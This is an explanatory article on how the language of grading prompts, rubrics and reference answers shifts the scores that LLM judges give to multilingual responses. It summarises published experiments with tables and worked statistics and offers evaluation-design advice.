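# How the language of the grading prompt affects scores given by AI judges

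## What a model judge reads and where language enters

A model judge is a large language model that grades the output of another model. The evaluator sends it a prompt containing grading instructions and the text to grade, and the judge returns a score or verdict, usually with a few sentences of reasoning. The method is also called "LLM-as-a-judge" or "autograding". Developers and outside testers use judges to compare chatbots and to audit them for harmful answers. The grading instructions are often in English even when the text is in Spanish, Hindi or Swahili, and the score can vary with the combination of languages even when the quality of the text is the same.

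Evaluators use model judges mostly because the alternatives are crude or expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) coined the term "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, while looking for a way to grade chatbots on open tasks such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii. Nobody can write a rule-based program that grades a blog post. Older automatic metrics count the words a response shares with a reference answer, so they penalise a good response that uses different words. Human graders do better but are slow and expensive. RAND, a US research organisation, describes the same problem.

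The judge's rubric defines what counts as good through a set of score levels with explicit criteria for each. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, divide the fixed part of a judge prompt into a role ("you evaluate answers to questions"), the rubric, and a required output format. The material to grade follows.

A reward model also scores responses but reads less text, because developers train it to output a numerical quality score without a written rubric. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave their reward models only an instruction and a response, laid out as a short conversation. A reward model therefore has no rubric language to choose, though the instruction and response are still in some language.

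### How a judge grades

In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one response and scores it on a fixed scale, often 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues point out that pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as systems are added, since ten systems make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Pointwise scoring needs only one call per response, but they note that it can miss small differences and that its scores may shift if the judge model changes.

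Either method can include a reference answer, a known good answer that the judge uses for comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 textbook-style guide, recommends this for factual questions that the judge may not reliably answer correctly. Whoever sets up the evaluation must also choose the language of the reference answer.

### Five places where someone chooses a language

For example, a Spanish-speaking user might ask a chatbot a question about the Moon, and the evaluator might grade the reply pointwise using a reference answer.

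| Part of the grading task | Example | Language here |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric and instructions | Score the answer from 1 to 5. 5 = correct and complete; 3 = partly correct; 1 = wrong. Explain your score briefly. | English |
| Question | ¿Por qué vemos siempre la misma cara de la Luna? | Spanish |
| Reference answer | The Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to circle the Earth. | English |
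| Response | Porque la Luna gira sobre sí misma en el mismo tiempo que tarda en dar una vuelta a la Tierra. | Spanish |
| Judge's written reasoning | The answer gives the correct cause and leaves nothing out. | English |

The Spanish response has the same meaning as the English reference answer, and a person fluent in both languages would give it a 5. The evaluator could have written the rubric, the reference answer, or both in Spanish. Each of the grading task's five parts can be in either language, which gives 32 possible versions.

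Projects use different versions but describe them in similar words. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, compare a full translation, in which every part is in Spanish or Basque, with a partial one that translates only the question and the response. In the partial version, as in the table, the reference answer stays in English. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) also describes an English judge prompt, but its reference answer is in the language of the response. Grouping the two projects as "English prompt" evaluations would hide this difference.

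Of the text a judge reads, its own reasoning is the part whose language evaluators are most likely to leave unspecified. Fu and Liu's template requires a justification of one or two sentences before the verdict but doesn't say which language to write it in. A language model writes from left to right, so the justification is part of what it reads when it produces the verdict. Writing good reasoning in a language is also a separate skill from scoring text in it. *M-Prometheus* (2025), which presents a family of open judges for more than 20 languages besides English, lists high-quality feedback in those languages as future work.

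Some evaluators add a translation step. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) includes a set-up in which the judge translates the response into English and then grades the translation. The score for the chatbot's Spanish answer then depends partly on how well the judge translates it.

### Why the choice is easy to miss

English is a common default for judge prompts, and there is a reasonable case for it. The legal-reasoning project kept its judge prompt in English for consistency and to prevent the quality of a translated prompt from affecting the grading. Fu and Liu also use an English prompt, with a slot for the name of the language under test, and cite earlier evidence that such prompts perform better. The English text then sits in a template file and looks like part of the software.

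*The Roles of English in Evaluating Multilingual Language Models* (2024) distinguishes English as an "interface", something like a command language for getting a task done, from English as a natural language. It objects to treating the English in a prompt as only an interface. A prompt that puts English instructions around Spanish text uses English as an interface, but the model still processes it as language. The paper adds that this mixture is unlike the natural code-switching of bilingual speakers.

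Published reports often give too little detail to tell which version the evaluators used. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers on multilingual judging and notes that their descriptions of the set-up vary widely and sometimes omit relevant details. The survey's own checklist for future work covers which languages a judge graded and where humans checked it, but not the language of the rubric. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance for outside evaluators from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends recording prompt templates and scoring settings along with the logs. A reader could then find the rubric language in the logs, but not from the summary table alone.

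The omission matters because it changes what an experiment measures. Zhou and colleagues gave their judges a rubric in each target language, so the rubric changed along with the question and response. Fu and Liu kept the same English instructions, apart from the language's name, and changed the rest. The first design measures what happens when a whole evaluation moves into another language, and the second measures how a judge with English instructions handles foreign text, so a judge could do well on one and badly on the other.

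### A simple model of a score

If a leaderboard uses an English judge prompt on Chinese answers, *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) warns, the results may mix answer quality with the judge's sensitivity to language. Pulling the two apart is easier with an explicit model of the score. NIST, the US standards institute, makes the general case for such models in its publication AI 800-3: common ways of analysing benchmarks can rest on implicit assumptions and confuse different notions of performance. For one judge and one way of setting up the prompt, this is enough:

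score = true quality + language offset + language interaction + noise

True quality is the score that careful, fluent human readers would give under the same rubric. It can differ between languages. A chatbot may write worse Swahili than English, for example, and an evaluation should detect that.

The language offset is the average change in score that language alone causes, and it is the same for every system graded. The language interaction is the part of language's effect on scores that varies between systems, items or judges. For example, a judge might give Swahili text generous scores in general, but less generous ones to a system that writes in a regional style. Noise is the remaining variation, including any difference between two runs of the same grading.

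Zhou and colleagues use a more detailed equation to study why identical content gets different scores in different languages. They split the score into the content of the response, the model's uncertainty about the text, a baseline for each language, and noise. Uncertainty is how improbable the text is according to the underlying language model. It varies between items within a language, so in the simpler equation its average for each language is part of the offset, and the rest is part of the interaction.

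To illustrate the terms with invented numbers, suppose systems A and B answer the same questions in English and Swahili. English is the baseline, with an offset of zero, and noise has averaged out.

| System and language | True quality | Offset | Interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, English | 3.80 | 0 | 0 | 3.80 |
| B, English | 3.50 | 0 | 0 | 3.50 |
| A, Swahili | 3.60 | +0.40 | −0.15 | 3.85 |
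| B, Swahili | 3.40 | +0.40 | +0.15 | 3.95 |

A shared offset can't change how two systems rank within one language. Both Swahili scores contain the same offset of 0.40, so it disappears when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. If the offset were the only problem, A would lead by 0.20 regardless of the offset's size. An interaction can change the ranking because it doesn't cancel. Here it lowers A's score and raises B's, so B finishes 0.10 ahead despite being the worse system.

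System A's true quality falls by 0.20 from English to Swahili, but its score rises by 0.05. Only one of the two scores contains the offset, so the difference between them includes all of it, along with any interaction. A claim like "our model works as well in Swahili as in English" rests on this difference.

The offset and the interaction also affect decisions based on a fixed cutoff. Suppose a company releases a system in a language only if its average score reaches 3.90, and neither system is good enough to pass in Swahili. The offset raises both scores close to the cutoff, and with the interaction only B reaches it, so the company releases the weaker system. The same arithmetic applies when a filter accepts or rejects individual responses.

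The model also fits pairwise comparison if we imagine that the judge gives each response a hidden score and picks the higher one. An offset shared by Swahili responses cancels out when both responses are in Swahili, but does not when one of them is in English.

The model is simpler than real scoring in a way that matters in practice. A judge that gives only whole marks cannot add 0.4 to a response, so an average offset of 0.4 might mean that two responses in five go up by a full point and the other three stay the same. A response that already earns the top mark of 5 cannot go up, so a test on excellent responses can miss an upward offset that would show up on mediocre ones.

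### Parallel items

The model is hard to apply because an evaluator sees only the score. If Swahili responses average 0.3 points more than English ones, the judge may be lenient in Swahili or the Swahili responses may be better. Evaluators usually distinguish the two with parallel items, which are test items with the same content in several languages. If the content is the same and equally well expressed, true quality is also the same, and any consistent difference in score comes from the offset and the interaction.

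The hard part is keeping the translation "equally well expressed". A translator can introduce a mistake or produce sentences that are correct but stiff. A translator may also improve a response that was meant to be bad by fixing its clumsy grammar. For some tasks, a correct response becomes incorrect when translated. One question in Zheng and colleagues' test set requires every sentence of the response to start with the letter A. A perfect English response might have a sentence beginning with "After", which becomes "Después" in Spanish, so the translated response fails and a judge is right to mark it down.

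Researchers deal with this in several ways. Zhou and colleagues used a test set that professionals had translated from English into 22 languages. Zubiaga and colleagues machine-translated their items and had professional translators correct one of the two test sets for accuracy and naturalness. In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how models carry out tasks when the instruction, the source text and the required answer are in different languages. They wrote the English and Chinese items separately from one shared specification instead of translating them directly, and kept the names, dates and room numbers that defined the task fixed. A second author checked that changing the language of one part left the right answer unchanged, and the team rewrote or dropped items that became ambiguous. They used machine tools to produce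 the Spanish items and had no native or near-native Spanish speaker to judge how natural those items sounded.

Imperfect translation can hide an offset as well as create the appearance of one. If translation lowers a response's real quality by 0.3 points and the judge adds 0.3 points for the language, the original and the translation get the same score and the judge looks neutral.

### Fleiss' kappa

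With parallel items, an evaluator can also measure how often a judge reaches the same verdict in every language. The usual statistic is Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters after removing the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Fu and Liu treat each language as a rater, so the judge's verdicts on the German items count as one rater's and its verdicts on the Thai items as another's.

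Suppose a judge marks four answers as correct or incorrect, each in three languages. It marks two answers correct in all three languages and one incorrect in all three. The remaining answer gets two "correct" verdicts and one "incorrect".

For each answer, count the share of language pairs that agree. That is 1 for the three unanimous answers and 1/3 for the split one, since only one of its three pairs matches. The average is 0.83. For chance agreement, take the verdicts together: 8 of 12 are "correct" and 4 are "incorrect", so two verdicts drawn at random would match with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.56. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

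kappa = (0.83 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.63, using unrounded values

If the judge instead marks the unanimously incorrect answer as correct in all three languages, agreement between the languages is still 0.83 on average. But 11 of the 12 verdicts are now "correct", so chance agreement rises to 0.85 and kappa drops to −0.09. When nearly all verdicts are the same, a single disagreement can bring kappa down to zero or below. This matters for multilingual studies because researchers often grade answers known to be correct, to be sure that the items are parallel, and a good judge should mark almost all of them "correct". Studies that report a low kappa from such a test should also report the raw agreement.

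Kappa also does not show which language got the higher scores, and on a 1-to-5 scale it treats a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. A judge that makes the same mistakes in every language can score very well on it, which is why Fu and Liu report accuracy as well.

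## Choosing the language of the rubric and instructions

An evaluator who grades responses in several languages can use one English rubric for all of them or translate the rubric into each language. Both approaches are common. Fu and Liu kept their instructions in English, as did the legal-reasoning project, while a government testing exercise translated its evaluation prompts. The choice can change a judge's average score in a language by more than a point on a five-point scale, and whether the score rises or falls depends on the judge model.

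### The case for each option

Using one English rubric for every language keeps the criteria and their wording the same. Translating the rubric can change the standard. For example, if the Hindi phrase for "mostly correct" sounds weaker than the English one, a judge may give a 4 to answers that would get a 3 under the English rubric. Using only English also leaves just one text to maintain. Language models are also trained on far more English than Hindi or Swahili, so they probably follow English instructions more reliably.

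Rubrics are also harder to translate than they look. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), which concerns judges of Korean customer-support dialogues, notes that they are full of negations, conditions and exceptions, where a small difference in reading changes the verdict. For example, a shop's rubric might include the rule "do not offer a refund without a receipt, unless the goods are faulty", and a translation that made the exception ambiguous would change the rule.

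The same paper gives a practical reason for using the local language. Companies outside the English-speaking world usually write their rubrics in the language of the service, because the people responsible for the rubric read and update it in that language. To use an English rubric, they would have to translate their own, with the risks that involves.

Another argument is that judges may grade more harshly when the rubric and the response are in different languages. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports exploratory checks on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with English rubrics. Spanish responses often scored lower than English responses to the same Spanish prompts, and translating the rubrics into Spanish raised the Spanish responses' average grade. The paper gives no figures for this, and a higher grade is not necessarily more accurate. But the researchers restricted their main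 evaluation to English because of this effect.

They also cite work on Japanese by Hisada and colleagues, which found that English rubrics can penalise appropriate responses and that many criteria need adapting to local conditions. Translation alone doesn't adapt them. If a criterion says the response should tell the user to call 911, a faithful Japanese translation still penalises a response that correctly gives Japan's ambulance number, 119. The evaluator has to change the criterion itself, and could do so just as well in English.

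### What translation does to scores

Mehrabi and colleagues ran the largest comparison. They collected 1.07 million scores, each on a scale from 1 to 5, from four judges whose weights anyone can download: Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The judges graded translations, summaries, answers to questions and maths solutions from 13 datasets in 27 languages, 18 of which the team classed as low-resource.

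The team tested nine prompting strategies, though not every strategy suited every task. Six of them changed the technique and kept the instructions in English:

- a plain prompt
- a prompt with examples of good and bad responses
- a prompt that asks for a score on each criterion first
- a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning
- a prompt that gives the judge a specialist role, such as a professional translator
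- a vote among three runs of the step-by-step prompt.

The remaining three strategies dealt with language directly. The first used English instructions that named the response language and told the judge not to penalise it. The second translated the instructions, rubric and score definitions into the response language. The third had the judge translate the response into English before grading it.

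To measure the effect of a translated prompt, the team took each judge's average score with that prompt and subtracted its average with the plain English one. The graded texts were identical. They report the result for 19 languages, including these:

| Language | Aya 32B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +0.22 | +1.84 | −0.91 | −0.58 |
| French | +0.20 | +1.24 | −0.68 | −0.74 |
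| Catalan | −0.06 | +1.82 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Persian | −1.19 | +1.25 | −0.37 | −0.78 |
| Swahili | −1.20 | +1.33 | −0.49 | −0.06 |
| Hausa | −1.56 | +1.19 | −0.19 | +0.07 |
| Yoruba | −2.16 | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Igbo | +0.02 | +0.48 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| Average of all 19 | −0.32 | +0.83 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

The averages hide large differences between languages. Aya's fall of 0.32 comes entirely from Persian, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba, and its changes in the other 15 languages average out to zero. An evaluator who tested Aya only in Spanish and French would conclude that translating the prompt was harmless or slightly helpful. Both Qwen judges show the reverse pattern, with large falls in Spanish and French and almost no change in most of the African languages.

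Overall, translated prompts also made scores vary more across languages. On translation and summarisation, the standard deviation of the language averages was 16% of the mean with translated prompts and 12% with the English prompt that named the response language. For Aya, the figures were 19% and 8%. Gemma's scores varied about as much with both.

The team then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the choice of judge, the choice of prompting strategy, and the interaction between them (the part that depends on the particular pairing).

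| Share of variation in scores | All tasks | Translation, human references only | Summaries | Question answering | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 8.7% | 4.8% | 43.8% | 25.1% | 22.2% |
| Strategy | 1.2% | 3.5% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Judge and strategy together (interaction) | 5.6% | 11.4% | 16.5% | 24.7% | 29.7% |

The share for strategy covers all nine strategies, so it doesn't isolate the language of the prompt. It also understates how much the prompt matters, because when a translated prompt raises Gemma's scores and lowers Aya's, the two changes partly cancel in that strategy's average and appear in the interaction instead. The interaction is larger than the share for strategy in every column, so a prompt tuned on one judge may not suit another. The ranking of strategies by average score also differed between judges. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.46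 for translation into or from high-resource languages and 0.04 for low-resource languages, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

### How far to trust these figures

Gemma's rise of 0.83 is weaker evidence of a language effect than it seems, because its English baseline was unusually low. With the plain English prompt, Gemma gave an average of 2.29 in question answering, 2.90 in maths and 3.15 in summarisation, well below the other judges on the same texts. Its scores with the other strategies, most of which are also in English, were in the normal range. So the plain prompt suited Gemma badly, and a different English prompt would also have produced much of the rise.

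The texts were mostly human-written reference answers, which should score near the top, so a two-point drop on good Yoruba text is very likely a mistake. But average scores in question answering and translation were already above 4.5, which left little room for a prompt to raise them. A judge that gave every text a 5 would also look perfect, so the scores can't show whether a prompt helps a judge tell good responses from bad ones.

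Native speakers checked only some of the translated prompts. The paper names verified versions for French, Spanish, Catalan and Persian, so the striking results for Yoruba, Hausa and Swahili could partly reflect poor translations. But the judges also disagreed in the four verified languages, where Gemma's scores rose by an average of 1.5 points and those of both Qwen judges fell by about 0.6. Aya's fall of 1.19 in Persian also came from a verified prompt.

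Besides language, the prompts differed in the judge's role and the scores required. The plain English prompt for grading translations describes the judge as "an evaluator" and requires a score on each criterion before the overall score. The Catalan version describes the judge as an expert and requires just one score with a brief justification. Either difference could affect the result, and researchers use the specialist-role strategy because they expect the role wording to matter.

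### Agreement with correct scores

A better test is whether translating the prompt brings the judge's scores closer to those of human graders. Mehrabi and colleagues were able to check this outside English on one dataset, about 12,500 machine translations in 11 African languages with human quality scores. The table gives the correlation between each judge's scores and the human scores.

| Prompt | Aya 32B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
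|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, naming the response language | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 |
| English, with a specialist role | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.366 |
| Translated | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 |

Translated prompts beat the first English prompt for three of the four judges, though only Gemma gained much. They were far worse for Aya. The specialist role was about as good as translation for both Qwen judges and much better for Aya, and it needed no translation. None of the 11 languages is among the four named as having verified prompts, so better translations might have improved the results.

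Aya's correlation of 0.219 probably overstates how poorly it judges translations. The correlation pools all the languages, so if translated prompts make Aya score more harshly only in Yoruba and Hausa, it falls even if Aya still ranks the translations correctly within each language. The harsher scoring would affect a comparison of Yoruba with Igbo, but not a comparison of two systems in Yoruba.

Zubiaga and colleagues found clearer support for English with a different kind of judge, small models fine-tuned to grade Spanish and Basque responses. They trained some judges on fully translated examples and others on examples that kept the rubric in English. On a test built like the training data, both kinds of judge scored more accurately with English instructions than with translated ones. When the test instructions were in English, judges trained with English rubrics reached a correlation of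 0.73 with the correct scores, compared with 0.56 for judges trained on fully translated examples.

The "correct" scores in that test came from GPT-4o, which had written each response to deserve a particular score. On a second test, with human scores and a different style of rubric, most combinations of training and test language gave similarly poor correlations, but English instructions still produced smaller errors. For judges trained on translated rubrics, the mean squared error (the average squared gap between the judge's score and the human one) was 2.96 with English instructions and 3.46 with translated ones. For judges trained on English rubrics, it was 4.42 with English instructions and 5.31 with translated ones.

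Full translation here includes the reference answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate how much of the benefit of English came from the rubric. It also provides little evidence about general-purpose models not fine-tuned for grading, the kind most evaluators use.

### Judging the work of coding agents

When the response is computer code, an evaluator can change the language of the prompt without translating the response. *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) did this with 55 AI development tasks that three coding agents (MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands) had attempted. The tasks have 365 requirements in total, such as loading the data and training a model. The judge finds the relevant files, collects evidence from them and decides whether the agent met each requirement.

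The team translated the judge's instructions and the requirements from English into Arabic, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, and native speakers reviewed the translations. Six models served as judges, for a total of 4,950 runs. The table shows the average percentage of a task's requirements that each judge marked as satisfied.

| Prompt language | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3.5-9B |
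|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.7 | 9.1 | 17.7 | 35.2 | 12.3 | 3.2 |
| Arabic | 26.2 | 18.4 | 14.5 | 51.7 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Turkish | 40.5 | 20.7 | 16.0 | 40.3 | 13.3 | 4.0 |
| Chinese | 41.5 | 9.1 | 13.1 | 36.7 | 14.1 | 3.7 |
| Hindi | 44.0 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 53.2 | 17.8 | 4.1 |

GPT-4o has the highest rate in English and Gemini has the highest in Arabic. Both differences remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gemini's lead in Hindi does not remain significant, and in Turkish and Chinese the two models' rates are too close to tell which is higher.

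The effect on pass rates is even larger if an agent passes a task when the judge marks more than half of the task's requirements as satisfied. With GPT-4o as the judge, agents pass 34% of tasks when the grading prompt is in English and 8% when it is in Arabic. With Gemini, they pass 24% in English and 48% in Arabic.

A high satisfaction rate only shows that a judge is lenient, yet Mahmood and colleagues call the judge with the highest rate the "strongest" in that language. If the agents had met 20% of the requirements, Gemini's 53.2% in Hindi would be much worse than GPT-5.4's 23.3%. Knowing which judge is better requires human labels of which requirements the agents met, and the paper has none in any of the languages. They report that GPT-4o was stricter about evidence in Arabic, more often rejecting placeholder files and claims that appeared only in the agent's log. That could well make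 its Arabic verdicts the more accurate ones.

The paper argues that the differences are unlikely to be artefacts because the judges disagree with each other too much to share a bias, but each judge could have its own bias. The agents' work was the same in every language, so if GPT-4o accepts 45% of the requirements in English and 26% in Arabic, many of its verdicts must be wrong in one language or the other.

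Switching from English to Arabic lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate for requirements about training a model from 78% to 12%, but raised it for requirements about loading data from 46% to 66%. According to the paper, language matters most for conceptually dense requirements, such as those about evaluation metrics, but GPT-4o's acceptance rate changed even more for model training. Because the effect depends so much on the type of requirement, adjusting every score by the same amount wouldn't correct it.

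The paper's main finding is that language can reverse the ranking of the judges. It doesn't discuss whether language also changes the ranking of the three coding agents, which most evaluators would want to know. It breaks the results down by agent only for GPT-4o, leaving the rest to a supplement, and notes that all three agents scored lowest in Arabic, but a shared drop need not change their order. Mehrabi and colleagues also leave the effect of prompts on system rankings to future work, so neither experiment shows that the rubric language changes which system ranks first.

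### Mixing English instructions with translated content

In a further test on 20 of the tasks with GPT-4o, Mahmood and colleagues put the judge's instructions back into English but left the requirements in Hindi or Arabic. This is close to what evaluators do when they put translated content into an English template.

| GPT-4o's satisfaction rate | Everything translated | Only the instructions in English |
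|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 42.8% | 23.2% |
| Arabic | 23.7% | 24.1% |

With English instructions, the Hindi rate fell by almost half, and the Arabic rate hardly changed. GPT-4o had given nearly the same rate in English and Hindi in the main experiment, so the drop came from combining the two languages, not from either one alone. The Arabic rate stayed below the English rate even with English instructions, which suggests that GPT-4o's strictness there came from the Arabic requirements.

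The paper suggests that GPT-4o handles the mixture better in Arabic because it saw more Arabic than Hindi in training, but this is a guess that can't be tested with two languages and one judge. Again, without labels, we can't tell whether the lower Hindi rate is more or less accurate. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an English template is neutral for every language.

Some tests find almost no effect. In a study of three Finno-Ugric languages, Chung and Freienthal checked the prompt language for Estonian and found a difference of under 0.05.

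### Other ways to improve the prompt

Fu and Liu also studied how the prompt affects a judge's consistency across languages, but they kept the prompt in the same language throughout. In their experiment with GPT-4o, they varied how detailed the rubric was and whether the judge had to explain its score. They cite earlier work by Ahuja and colleagues for using English, but that work measured how well models carry out tasks, not how well they grade.

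Asking the judge to explain its verdict raised agreement between languages in all four comparisons. The largest gain was on question answering with a general rubric, where Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.25 to 0.32. The other gains were 0.015 or less. A more detailed rubric did not reliably help, and on question answering it lowered kappa from 0.32 to 0.22 when the judge also gave explanations. All the graded answers were correct, which makes kappa sensitive to a few stray verdicts, so these differences are weak evidence. They suggest that adding detail to a rubric won't by itself make it work the same way in every language.

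Telling the judge to ignore language does not seem to be enough either. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* instructed the judge not to favour a language unless it was directly relevant, but the verdicts still changed with the language of the answers. The paper suggests trying bilingual rubrics, which give each criterion in both languages, but does not test them.

All of these experiments change the language of a rubric without controlling how its items are phrased. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* addresses this problem by varying both, using Korean and English rubrics and judges from different providers. Two of its hypotheses are that the judges agree less with each other when the rubric is in Korean and that paired examples narrow the gap. An evaluator who has to translate a rubric can reduce the risk of such disagreement by splitting a rule with several conditions into separate short criteria.

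### Which language to choose

An English rubric is the safer default for an evaluator who cannot test the judge. It should name the response language and give the judge a specific role. When judges scored African-language translations, their correlation with human scores was never more than about 0.03 lower with the English specialist-role prompt than with the translated prompt, while for Aya it was 0.19 lower with the translated prompt. A judge fine-tuned on English rubrics should also get an English rubric. The Hindi result for GPT-4o is the main reason to doubt this default.

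A translated rubric makes more sense if the people responsible for it work in the target language, or if it depends on local terms that have no good English equivalent. A fluent speaker should check it against the original, especially the score definitions and any exceptions. The evaluator should also translate the whole prompt, including headings and output instructions, so that the judge doesn't get a mix of languages. If the criteria are wrong for the country, they need rewriting whichever language the evaluator chooses.

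If fluent graders can score even a small sample, the evaluator can run both versions of the prompt on that sample and keep the one that agrees better with the graders. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends this kind of check in the target languages, because a judge that works in English may not work in Bengali. Choosing the version that gives higher average scores would be a mistake, since that only selects the more lenient judge.

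Without such graders, the evaluator can still run both versions to see whether the choice matters. If the systems rank in the same order and the same responses pass, the evaluator can keep whichever rubric is easier to maintain. If the results differ, the published experiments don't show which version to trust for an untested combination of judge, task and language, and that includes the newest models, since the experiments used older ones. The evaluator should then report both results and treat any conclusion that depends on the rubric language as unsettled until fluent readers have graded some of the responses.

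## Reference answers in another language and translated responses

Besides the rubric, many judge prompts contain an English reference answer. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, whose work this section covers below, note that good references are plentiful in English and scarce in most other languages. An evaluator who has English references and, say, Telugu responses can do one of three things:

- show the judge the English reference and the untranslated response
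- translate the reference into Telugu
- translate the response into English and grade everything in English.

Researchers have tested the language of the reference answer less than any other choice in the judge prompt. Only one published experiment seems to change that language alone, and it covers only French.

Some fields avoid the problem because references already exist in many languages. For example, the EU officially translates its court judgments into all 24 of its languages. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* took references from a set of these judgments with keyphrases in each language.

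### How much a reference matters

Experiments in English show that a reference can change scores a lot. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five judges reference answers of different quality, each labelled with the score it deserved. When the reference deserved between 1 and 4, three judges tended to give the response a score close to the reference's. Agreement with human graders generally rose with the quality of the reference and was highest when the reference deserved full marks. For two judges, references that deserved 3 or less did not improve accuracy.

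This is a reason to worry about bad translations. If translation makes a full-mark reference answer worse, the judge still sees it labelled "Score 5".

A reference makes less difference when the judge can find the right content elsewhere in the prompt. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) used a judge to grade translations into five languages. Adding a reference changed the correlation between the judge's scores and native speakers' scores by less than 0.07. The judge could already see the source text, which contains everything a translation should say.

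### English references with untranslated responses

Keeping the English reference avoids translation errors, but the judge has to match facts across languages. Suppose the reference gives the height of Everest as 29,032 feet and a German response gives it as "8.849 Meter". To mark this correct answer as correct, the judge must convert the units and interpret the full stop as the German thousands separator. An English reference is also little help in judging fluency or style, because it isn't an example of good German.

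In *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) built a series of judges called Hercule for this set-up, one for each of six languages: Bengali, French, German, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. The question and response are in that language, while the rubric, reference answer and judge's feedback are in English. They fine-tuned each judge from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 100,000 machine-translated examples.

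They also built a test set, RECON, from 500 human-written prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote an English reference answer that deserved a 5 and a response meant to deserve a particular score from 1 to 5. The researchers checked that the responses matched their intended scores. Human translators then translated the prompts. GPT-4o translated the responses, and the translations were corrected by people who were told not to fix the deliberate mistakes in the low-scoring responses.

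The table shows how well judges' scores agreed with the intended scores, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts a two-point disagreement as twice as bad as a one-point disagreement.

| Judge | Bengali | German | French | Hindi | Telugu | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English reference | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Hercule, English reference | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
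| Hercule, no reference | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Hercule, French reference | – | – | 0.73 | – | – | – |

Hercule's agreement averages 0.73 and is higher than GPT-4o's in every language, but Hercule was trained on examples in the same format as the test, and GPT-4o presumably was not. Removing the reference lowered agreement by 0.06 to 0.09. This comparison used a separate version of the judge trained without references, so the drop measures how much references help a judge trained to use them.

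Hercule's lead over GPT-4o was less consistent on ordinary chatbot responses. Native speakers graded responses to 100 prompts in each of four languages, with three graders per response. Hercule's scores correlated better with theirs than GPT-4o's did in Bengali (0.42 against 0.37), Telugu (0.74 against 0.62) and Urdu (0.78 against 0.67), but worse in Hindi (0.53 against 0.61). The graders' agreement with each other was only 0.38 to 0.46, so small differences between the judges are weak evidence that one is better.

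A small model seems to need training in matching an English reference to a response in another language. When the team trained the same base model on all-English examples and tested it on RECON, its agreement was 0.71 in French but 0.39 in Urdu and 0.08 in Hindi. The version trained on French responses with English references reached 0.69 in Hindi, although that training included no Hindi responses.

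Even a trained judge doesn't always use the reference. The team looked at cases where a judge's score was wrong by two points or more. On complex reasoning questions, the judge had often worked out its own answer and overlooked the reference. Its answers tended to be right in German and French but were often wrong in the lower-resource languages.

### References can make an untrained judge worse

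Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025) also used RECON in *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators*, but they prompted ten general-purpose models without extra training. Most of the models graded worse with a reference than without one. The table shows, for four of them, how much adding the reference changed the correlation between the model's scores and the correct scores.

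| Response language | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | GLM-4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +0.009 | +0.031 | +0.035 | −0.376 |
| German | −0.029 | −0.068 | +0.029 | −0.406 |
| French | −0.043 | −0.016 | +0.046 | −0.421 |
| Hindi | −0.117 | −0.135 | +0.037 | −0.417 |
| Urdu | −0.128 | −0.182 | +0.021 | −0.242 |
| Bengali | −0.148 | −0.243 | +0.064 | −0.395 |
| Telugu | −0.200 | −0.282 | −0.010 | −0.403 |

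For Gemini and Llama, the reference helped slightly in English, did a little harm in German and French, and did much more harm in the four South Asian languages. We would expect this if these judges had trouble comparing an English reference with a response in a distant language. The paper doesn't state the language of its references, but RECON supplies them in English.

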